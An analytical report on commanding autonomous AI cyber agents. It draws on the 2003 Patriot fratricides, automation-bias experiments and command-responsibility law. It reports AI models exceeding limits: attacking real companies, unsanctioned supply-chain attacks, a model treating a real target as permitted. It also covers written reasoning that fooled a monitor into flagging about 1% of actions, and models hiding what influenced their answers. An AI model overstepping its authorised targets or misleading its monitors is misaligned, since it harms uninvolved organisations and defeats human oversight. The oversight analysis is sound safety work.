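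*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the testing institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

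The test conditions favoured the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start. A military network under active defence should be harder to break into, but an armed force that wanted an offensive agent would presumably also remove the safeguards.

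The 15-hour figure is a problem for units that rely on periodic checks, because an agent as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could compromise an entire network between two of the Army's daily check-ins. More capable agents also do not seem to be more restrained. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

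### From company tests to military units

Military units face almost the same risk of mistaking a test environment's boundaries. Armed forces also buy test ranges and agents from contractors, and the two organisations can easily misunderstand each other about whether a range is connected to outside networks. Before an agent starts work, a commander can order someone to check whether outside networks can be reached from its environment. The commander can also give the agent a list of permitted systems, so that it does not treat every system it can reach as a permitted target.

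Stating the limits once may not be enough. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its limits immediately before its next step, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three steps earlier, the model stopped in only 40%. The original run lasted almost 1,900 steps, so an instruction given at the start could become ineffective long before it was needed. This is a good argument for Oktenli's proposal to enforce limits outside the model, where they do not depend on the model attending to an instruction.

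The Army should also watch for agents that treat the real network as a sandbox after training in one. Anthropic suspects that models trained largely in simulations tend to treat a situation as simulated when it is unclear whether it is real. An Army agent that does this could be careless with the real network.

Late discovery would probably be a worse problem for a military unit. Anthropic could search old records because it had kept them, but the Army wants its offensive agents to report little and remove themselves afterwards. A commander who accepts this for secrecy should at least save the orders, whatever the agent sends back and the exact version of the model. Investigators could not replay the agent's decisions without that version, so the unit should archive it when switching to a new one.

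An agent's written reasoning can also mislead whoever reviews its logs. Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the Mythos 5 records, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. An officer supervising an agent should therefore look at what it did before reading its explanation, which may not be trustworthy.

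Secrecy limits what a military unit can do after a mistake. Anthropic could warn the organisations its models had entered, but a unit whose agent broke into a neutral company might be unable to warn it without exposing the operation. If the company found the intrusion first, its government could mistake it for a deliberate attack.

On a hostile network, an agent may also be deceived. The notice that restrained Opus 4.7 appeared on the target's own system, and an enemy could put the same notice on every server it owns. A military agent would have to ignore the notice on an enemy server but obey it on a hospital's, without always knowing which it has reached.

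In the company tests, any sign that a target was real was a reason to stop. A military agent is meant to operate against real targets and has lawful orders to attack some of them, so training it to recognise that a target is real would not be enough. The case closest to a commander's problem is therefore Opus 4.7, which correctly identified its target as real and erred only in treating the attack as permitted.

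## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 and the limits of human supervision

Anthropic thought that watching its test runs live would have helped expose the break-ins sooner, and it probably would have. But people who watch a machine can also miss its mistakes or act on them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen while trained soldiers were at the controls. American and British investigators examined what those soldiers knew, so the shootdowns provide unusually good evidence of whether people who supervise an automated weapon understand it.

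A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The software follows rules that engineers wrote, so it should be easier to understand than an AI agent.

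### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the crew's radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. They queried the object with Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, instantly killing both men in the Tornado.

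The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and its lack of response to identification signals. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile that exist worldwide, and an aircraft descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

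The crew knew none of this and had few means of finding out. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The encrypted mode was working at the battery, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

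Automation bias, the usual name for what went wrong, only partly fits this case because the crew had almost no other evidence that could have made them doubt the machine. The symbol and the missing IFF reply both suggested a threat. Their training had also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it focused on recognising generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. A crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited a few more seconds, although that is a lot to ask of people who think a missile is about to hit them.

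### The US Navy Hornet

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave commanders a second look at each target.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 Hornet back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays the official summary of what followed. The battery alerted a command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and thought the missile was heading towards it. Each report made the other units more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed White.

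Hawley describes the last step differently. He says the officer directing the engagement ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know that the order would have this effect or forgot it under pressure. Hawley says that there was no ballistic missile and that radar interference had created a false track. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile and found the Hornet instead.

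The public record does not settle which version is right. The official summary did not explain what had fooled the operators. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the same summary, adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but it also gives no details. If Hawley is right, the precaution that followed the first shootdown helped cause the second, because it turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. Lifting the pause on an AI agent could likewise set off actions the officer did not intend, so the officer needs to know what the agent will do next, including any queued actions.

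The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. They ran the same kind of software and shared their conclusions, so they could easily make the same mistake, as copies of one AI agent can.

### What the Army knew and its crews did not

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the defense secretary, considered Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But the panel found serious shortfalls that contributed to the shootdowns. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone".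 The operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, points out that US Patriot units fired on only 11 targets in total. Two of these were wrongful shootdowns, so 18% of the units' engagements were against their own side. The error rate looks much lower, about one in 20,000, when measured against all coalition flights.

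Both figures are correct, but an operator needs the second one. When real missiles are rare, false alarms make up a large share of all alarms even if the software almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile. A crew could rightly believe that such mistakes are rare and still trust the software far too much when it reports a missile. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that looks for intruders on the Army's network, where nearly every computer is uncompromised.

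Operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and according to Hawley, operator training never covered it. The Army's own inquiry criticised that training as rote drills and concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with such limited preparation. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Major General Michael Vane, who then headed the air defence branch, complained of an "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

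The crews' ignorance was avoidable, because testers already knew about the weakness. This is somewhat encouraging for commanders, since an organisation can tell its operators what its testers have found. It is less encouraging for commanders who use AI agents, because testers may not know the agents' weaknesses either.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley supported this in 2007 but was more doubtful ten years later. He argues that people are very poor at watching a machine for hours while nothing happens and then stepping in with a full grasp of the situation. In his view, a system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice. He also warns that operators who insist on checking too much would be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

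Hawley's doubts show what the panel's recommendation requires, but they don't refute it. More human control would have helped the Tornado crew only if the Patriot crew had also had a better air picture and practice in using it. Hawley reports that the Army added oversight of firing decisions after 2003 and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. It did not lengthen training substantially, and crews still moved on before becoming truly proficient. When tests of later software departed from the script, the same kinds of incident occurred.

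The quickest response was to stop relying on the crews' judgment. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred the crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of combat, though there were no more missiles to intercept.

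### No charges and a disputed reprimand

US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Command officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's faulty IFF. The British inquiry agreed that a working IFF would have prevented the engagement, but five of the eight contributory factors it listed concerned the Patriot side: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures.

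Accounts of the Hornet case conflict. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand from a general for the officer directing the engagement, for not stopping it after launch. Both accounts may be true, because the Army may not have followed the recommendation, or Central Command may not have counted a reprimand as discipline. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board had judged the officer in hindsight. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, did not want anyone punished either.

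Sparing the crews seems right, since they mostly did what the Army had taught them. The more important decisions were made earlier by people higher up, who approved the broad criteria, left false alarms out of the training, and sent a battery to war ahead of its communications equipment. No published account identifies a superior who answered for those decisions. Perhaps none of the decisions looked reckless at the time. But under the doctrine that commanders answer for whatever their units do, one would expect at least one senior officer to have accepted responsibility by name, as the head of Central Command did after the 2017 raid in Yemen.

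### Experiments on trust in a machine's advice

Investigations begin with a failure, so they can't show how common such mistakes are, but experiments can. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries a task similar to a Patriot crew's. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile by checking it against a few known features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture.

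In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could keep or change their answer, and the main measure was how often they changed it.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and 16% for those with the highest. Their explanation is that people who know a little about a subject tend to overrate their understanding, whereas people who know a lot have learned where the technology fails.

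That is plausible, but changing an answer measures reliance rather than error, since half of the advice was correct. The 16% is also an estimate for people at the top of the scale, and the survey included few of them. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about a third of the maximum, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all these rounds, including those where the advice was correct, compared with 9.0% for the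 public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Future officers therefore seem less prone to automation bias than other people of their age, which is good news for commanders. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for AI background, general trust in AI and practice scores. AI background had no significant effect of its own, but they tested only for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed a curve like the one in the first study. The researchers suspect that military training explains the difference, but they could not prove it. The three-year gap between the surveys may also matter, because ChatGPT appeared during that time and gave many people their first experience of a fluent machine being wrong.

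The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public's rates were almost the same in both conditions, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Knowing how well a particular system has performed may protect people better than knowing about AI in general, and Patriot crews lacked that kind of knowledge. A short general course, such as the curriculum President Trump's memorandum ordered in June 2026, could even leave some officers at the level of knowledge where reliance peaks.

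People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

In the experiment, cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, but this figure probably overstates their distrust because it presumably includes people who were already right and kept their answer. The advice was correct in about half of the rounds, so taken literally, the figure would mean that cadets rejected correct advice nearly nine times out of ten, even though they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly without help.

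The experiment had other limits that matter for cyber operations. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and it tested only whether people acted on bad advice, not whether they failed to act because the machine raised no alarm. An analyst would make the second kind of error by missing an intruder that an agent had overlooked. Better agents may make this worse, because people may stop checking an agent that has been right for six months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

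It is still unclear whether over-reliance on software contributed to a far deadlier mistake, the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot tell whether an officer overlooked evidence against the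 recommendation or, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, had little else to go on.

### Whether an AI agent can explain itself

After the Tornado was lost, investigators could examine the Patriot's classification criteria and explain why the computer had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. An AI agent has no such list of criteria, so a commander would be tempted to ask the agent for its reasons instead, or to read the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer.

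Researchers test this reasoning by giving a model a question along with a clue that points to a particular answer, then seeing whether the clue changes its answer. If it does, they check whether the model mentions the clue. A model that follows the clue but justifies its answer on other grounds has given a misleading explanation, however sensible it sounds.

Early results for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, were fairly hopeful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned such hints significantly more often than other models did. But the measured rates vary a great deal. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the cases where it had an influence, whereas Chen and colleagues had put the figure at 39% in 2025. Much of that difference presumably comes from which hints each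 team chose and how it counted acknowledgments. A commander should not treat either number as a fixed property of the model.

*Lie to Me* reports that models from every family it tested were less open about hints that relied on social pressure than about hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a problem for a military hierarchy. If an officer tells an agent that a server looks hostile, the agent may agree because the officer said so but give purely technical reasons, which the officer would mistake for independent confirmation.

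A supervisor can learn much more about what influenced an agent from its reasoning than from its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In another 11.8%, it appeared in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one time in eight for someone who read the reasoning.

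Even the better figure overstates how well a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced it. The researchers searched for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without stating that the hint decided its answer. They also knew what to look for because they had planted it, while a commander would have to find an unknown influence in a log that might be thousands of steps long. Reasoning can also be complete and still wrong, as when Anthropic's model wrote that everything around it was simulated.

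These results suggest that units should keep an agent's full reasoning as well as its report. That would be difficult with the Army's planned offensive agents, whose commanders would mostly receive short summaries, which leave out more than other kinds of explanation.

Another approach is to examine what happens inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic's interpretability team does this work and says on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced a change of direction in the team's *Interpretability team priorities update*. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and monitors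 based on them already run in Anthropic's products. But the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Such a tool could give a commander a useful check on the agent's reports. If the agent writes that a server is hostile but the tool detects signs of uncertainty, someone should look at the server before the agent acts. Agreement between the two would not prove the agent right, since its report could match its internal state and still be wrong. The tools also need access to the model's internals, so a unit that rents its model from a company would depend on that company for the check as well.

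## Whether a commander could be convicted for an autonomous cyber attack

Nobody suspected a war crime in the Patriot shootdowns, because the airmen killed were allies. People would suspect one immediately if an AI agent shut down a hospital in an enemy country. Lawyers would probably start with command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine suits human troops much better than software. Under current law, a court could convict a commander who had clear warning, but more likely for the commander's own decision to launch or continue the attack than for any crime attributed to the agent. A careful commander who had no warning would probably not be convicted, and neither would some careless commanders.

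### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Tribunals developed command responsibility mainly after the Second World War. A US military commission convicted General Tomoyuki Yamashita over atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines, without direct evidence that he knew of them. As *“Reason to know” in the international law of command responsibility* (2022) recounts, the commission thought the crimes so open, systematic and close to him that it could reasonably attribute knowledge of them to him. States later wrote the doctrine into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the statutes of the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The International Committee of the Red Cross also counts it as customary law. The United States has not joined the ICC, but the court can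 try crimes committed on a member state's territory whatever the nationality of the accused.

The prosecutor must show that the superior had effective control over the subordinate, which courts define as the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. Rank creates only a presumption of control. In 2016, ICC trial judges convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic. They listed signs of control, such as the power to issue orders and have them obeyed, to discipline and remove fighters, and to send them into battle or withdraw them. Appeal judges acquitted Bemba in 2018, partly because they thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties of commanding distant troops. A commander whose autonomous agent seldom reports could make a similar argument.

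A subordinate must also have committed a crime or be about to commit one. For an attack on a hospital, the most obvious crime in the Rome Statute is "intentionally directing attacks" against it when it is not a military objective.

Courts differ on what a superior must have known. Under customary law, in the ICRC's wording, the superior must have known or "had reason to know" of the crimes. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, point to the case of the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges rejected a negligence standard and required information that was actually available to the superior and put him on notice. They also held that knowing of just any risk, however low, is not enough for guilt. An officer's general awareness that agents sometimes misclassify machines would therefore not suffice.

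Article 28 of the Rome Statute is stricter on military commanders than a "reason to know" standard because it covers those who "should have known". ICC judges have read this as a duty to make inquiries even without a warning. *"Reason to know"* argues that the two standards differ little, because a commander has reason to know whatever ordinary supervision would reveal. US military courts have often required actual knowledge, which is more lenient than either standard, as in the 1971 trial of Captain Ernest Medina, whose company carried out the My Lai massacre in Vietnam.

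Finally, the superior must have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities. The Yugoslavia tribunal held, in a ruling that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, that punishing the culprits later does not make up for a failure to prevent the crime.

Lawyers disagree about whether this failure must also have caused the crime. Article 28 covers crimes committed "as a result of" a failure to exercise proper control, but the Yugoslavia tribunal found no such requirement in customary law. Some ICC judges ask whether the crime would have happened without the failure, some accept a high probability that proper control would have prevented it, and others see no need for a causal link. A causal test can't apply to every failure, since a commander's failure to punish a crime can't have caused that crime. The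 test would matter most if an agent acted too fast for any order to stop it.

### The weapon as a subordinate

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) make the most developed argument for applying this doctrine to software. They accept that a commander who deliberately aims an autonomous cyber weapon at civilians is guilty as a perpetrator, and that the doctrine applies in the ordinary way when soldiers commit crimes with the weapon. For cases in which no person intended the harm, they propose treating the weapon itself as the commander's subordinate.

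They argue that soldiers can make their own decisions but still count as subordinates because they act within a system of training, orders, supervision and correction. An autonomous weapon acts within a comparable system, except that the commander controls it by technical means. The commander can give it orders, restrict its targets, monitor it, replace it and withdraw it, which are powers similar to those in the Bemba list. On their account, a weapon that departs from its instructions has processed the information differently rather than disobeyed, so its action remains within the command.

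Whether the commander's control is *effective* depends on the weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias readily find effective control where the software has a short list of targets and the commander can watch the operation and abort it. They consider it doubtful where the software acts too fast, sends back more data than anyone can absorb, or works in a closed network beyond the commander's reach. A rogue weapon, which pursues a goal outside its mission, is not under effective control.

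This has the awkward result that commanders' defence becomes stronger as they keep less control. An officer who released one of the Army's planned silent agents without a stop signal could argue that there was no effective control and therefore no command responsibility. Buchan and Tsagourias would reply that the duty to control continues after launch, and that reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon they cannot control, predict or test. That is sensible, but it shows that the officer was careless, not that the officer had effective control. The fault in such a case is the decision to release the agent, and a court would do better to judge that decision directly.

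Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison between autonomous weapons and subordinates. Commanders can also restrict, replace and withdraw missiles, but that does not make missiles subordinates. Nor can a commander punish software or send it to court, so Spadaro concludes that the commander lacks effective control in the legal sense. Buchan and Tsagourias have a partial answer, because the Bemba trial judges defined "repress" broadly enough to include restraining, which could cover fixing a weapon or taking it out of service. But an officer can do the same with a faulty missile, so Spadaro seems right that this kind of control does not distinguish a subordinate from a tool.

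The comparison raises some practical problems for commanders whichever side is right. Programmers may shape an agent's behaviour more than the officer who releases it does. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat a programmer as a second commander only in very exceptional cases, and would never treat a manufacturer as one. Agents may also create sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists command responsibility among the rules at stake when a sub-agent exceeds the authority delegated to it, but each added layer of agents would make effective control harder to prove.

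An agent may also remain in a network after its commander has left the job. Courts have refused to hold new commanders responsible for crimes committed before they took command. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, and would require new commanders who learn of a weapon's past crimes to reprogram or retire it. New commanders would also have to try to stop a dormant weapon from activating if they knew it would commit a crime.

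### Whether software can commit a crime

Even if an agent could be a subordinate, it would still have to commit a crime, and this is the weakest step in the argument. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta examines the prior question of whether anything an autonomous weapon does can count as its "act" for legal responsibility. Buchan and Tsagourias assume that it can, and offer two ways around the lack of a guilty mind.

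One argument is that the software itself has the required state of mind. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. On this view, a weapon that has recognised a target is aware of it, and may be virtually certain that its action will destroy it. The argument sounds strange for a worm like Stuxnet, but a little less strange for an agent like Claude Opus 4.7, which identified a company as real and attacked it anyway.

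Yet the argument fails for the most likely kind of error, misidentifying the target. An agent that mistakes a hospital's server for an air defence computer does not know, in any sense, that it is attacking a hospital. A soldier who made the same honest mistake would not commit a crime either, because a mistake of fact is a defence if it negates the required intent or knowledge.

Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the other approach, which treats the harmful act as enough by itself. They argue that courts can convict a commander without identifying the individual culprits, and so without examining each culprit's mind. They also argue that the duty to intervene begins before a crime is complete, and that a commander can be liable for not stopping a mentally ill soldier from killing civilians even if the law excuses the soldier. Finally, they understand command responsibility as punishing the commander's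 own neglect of duty rather than the subordinate's crime.

None of this quite shows that a crime can happen without intent. Judges who cannot name the soldiers who burned a village can still infer that whoever did it meant to. The early duty to intervene explains why commanders must act on a suspicion, but does not turn an accident into a crime. A mentally ill soldier may fully intend to shoot the people in front of him, even though his illness removes the blame. Spadaro adds that such excuses are exceptional, whereas software never has the mental element.

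The larger difficulty is that in war, the act alone often does not show whether a crime was committed. Disabling a hospital's computers is a crime if somebody deliberately targets them. It may be lawful if it is the incidental and proportionate result of an attack on an air defence server, and it may be an accident if an agent misread a label. The difference depends largely on what somebody knew or intended.

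The argument about neglect of duty is stronger, and the Yugoslavia tribunal took a similar view of its own statute. But Article 28 makes commanders responsible for "crimes" committed by their forces, and Spadaro reports that most scholars and judges think it holds them responsible for those crimes rather than for neglect. The International Criminal Court's statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. A prosecutor could answer that Article 28 defines a form of liability, not a crime. Even so, the prosecution's case would openly rest on an analogy between software and soldiers, which would help the defence.

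Command responsibility still applies if a human subordinate, such as an operator, uses the agent to commit a crime. But Spadaro concludes that if the agent's autonomy means the operator had no criminal intent, the operator's superior escapes liability too.

### The forty-machine operation and the hospital

In the earlier example, a commander's agent must pass 40 machines to reach an air defence server. Suppose the agent may disable anything it takes for a threat, and it shuts down a hospital's main server by mistake, causing patients to die. The deaths make it easier to call the operation an attack. If the agent had only deleted records, the prosecutor would also face the unsettled question of whether data is an "object" in the law of armed conflict. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* describes a workshop where this question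 was a prominent topic. The ICC also concentrates on war crimes that are large in scale or part of a plan, so the case might be more likely to reach a national court.

Suppose that testers showed the agent ten medical servers and it mistook three for military ones. The commander read the test report and released the agent anyway. Buchan and Tsagourias would say that the commander should have known what would happen, and the report would probably also meet the customary test of notice. On Spadaro's view, the agent still committed no crime. A first malfunction, like the one in the test, may be nobody's crime, but it puts the operator and commander on notice. If the operator then runs the faulty system with a criminal state of mind, the commander is liable for failing to prevent it.

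The report also helps to prove that the commander is guilty as a perpetrator, which the ICC allows only if the commander was virtually certain that the harm would occur. The chance of a mistake was about 30% if the route passed one medical server, which is far from certain, but the chance of at least one mistake was about 97% (1 − 0.7^10) if it passed ten and the errors were independent. A prosecutor could then argue that a commander who knew roughly how many medical servers were on the route also knew that a medical system would be hit in the ordinary course of events.

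Suppose an agent sent to attack an air defence server also disabled a clinic's appointment computer and reported it. The commander could have stopped the agent but let it continue because it was close to the server. An hour later, it shut down a hospital. This is the prosecutor's best case because the commander knew about the earlier damage and had the time and means to stop the agent, which would have saved the hospital. The only missing element is a crime by a subordinate, and the prosecutor may not need one, since the commander knowingly continued an attack that had already gone wrong.

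The commander's state of mind remains uncertain. After one clinic computer has been disabled, another mistake is likely but not certain. The ICC does not generally accept recklessness (knowingly taking a serious risk) as enough to convict. Additional Protocol I treats attacks on civilians as crimes only if they are "wilful", and Spadaro notes that the Red Cross commentary takes this term to include recklessness. A national court using the protocol's standard might therefore convict a commander whom the ICC would acquit.

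Timing also matters, because if the clinic and the hospital had gone down four seconds apart, the commander would have had no real chance to intervene. If the agent was out of reach, Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that the commander might have to tell the enemy that a weapon was loose in its network. Few commanders would do this willingly, but it might be the only way left to protect the patients.

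Nothing in the commander's files suggested a problem with medical systems, and nothing had gone wrong before the hospital. Whether the commander could be convicted in this case depends on why there was no warning.

### The duty to understand, and the reward for ignorance

If the commander had ordered realistic tests that included medical systems, and the agent had passed them, an acquittal would be fair and likely under any standard. Buchan and Tsagourias agree that commanders need only know what a reasonable commander in their position would have known, and that a reasonable but wrong assessment is a defence.

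A commander may have had no warning because they never asked for any tests. Under customary law, nothing would then have put the commander on notice, because no information was available. Malik and colleagues add that an agent acting at machine speed may give no warning before the harm is done. A commander who knew nothing about the agent could therefore be in a better legal position than one who had studied it, which is an uncomfortable result.

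A commander with a duty to understand the weapon could not always plead ignorance. The *Tallinn Manual*, which Buchan and Tsagourias quote, states that a wilful or negligent failure to acquire an understanding of cyber operations is "never justification for lack of knowledge". Spadaro finds a similar duty implied in the rule of constant care, since commanders cannot follow the rules on attacks without knowing how their weapons work. Under such a duty, judges would compare the commander with a competent officer who had asked which systems the testers covered. Ignorance would be no defence if the answer would have exposed the fault, but the commander would still be acquitted if even good tests would have missed it.

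The table shows how four commanders would probably fare under each test of knowledge, assuming for now that the agent's action counts as a crime.

| What the commander did before release | Actual knowledge (many US military cases) | Reason to know (customary law) | Should have known (Article 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the failed test report | Arguable | Probably met | Probably met |
| Received the report but never opened it | Probably not met | Probably met | Probably met |
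| Never asked for tests that would have exposed the fault | Not met | Probably not met | Probably met |
| Ordered sound tests, which the agent passed | Not met | Not met | Not met |

So without a duty to understand, the law rewards some kinds of ignorance. Customary law may well protect an officer who made sure that no report existed, though it does not protect one who left a report unopened, because the information only has to be available. The legal scholar Guénaël Mettraux reads the Yugoslavia cases as excusing commanders who do not seek readily available evidence, but *“Reason to know”* rejects that reading. The actual-knowledge test is the worst of the three in this respect, because it makes reading the report a legal risk.

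The duty has to be realistic, or officers would refuse to use agents or fill their files with test reports they do not understand. Buchan and Tsagourias expect commanders to understand a weapon well enough to be confident that it will comply with the law, and to be able to intervene if it doesn't. They do not expect commanders to check every line of code or predict everything the weapon will do. Commanders should also install available upgrades that make the software better at recognising civilian networks, and should not let automatic updates undermine its compliance.

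However, a duty to understand affects only the knowledge element. If Spadaro is right that software cannot commit a crime, a commander who never asked for tests would still escape command responsibility, and the duty would have more practical effect on military discipline.

### Direct liability for the attack

Prosecutors could instead charge commanders for what they did themselves. The International Criminal Court's statute lists no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, meaning one that does not distinguish between military and civilian targets. The nearest crimes are intentionally attacking civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm.

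These would cover a commander who used an agent's autonomy to disguise an attack on a hospital, and perhaps the commander whose route passed ten medical servers, but not one who was merely careless. Buchan and Tsagourias concede that when a weapon makes its own targeting decisions in a changing environment, one cannot say that the commander intended the crime or knew it would happen. A commander who carelessly releases an agent may violate the law of war by failing to take precautions, but Spadaro points out that this failure is not in itself an international crime.

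### Discipline, and the claim that there is no gap

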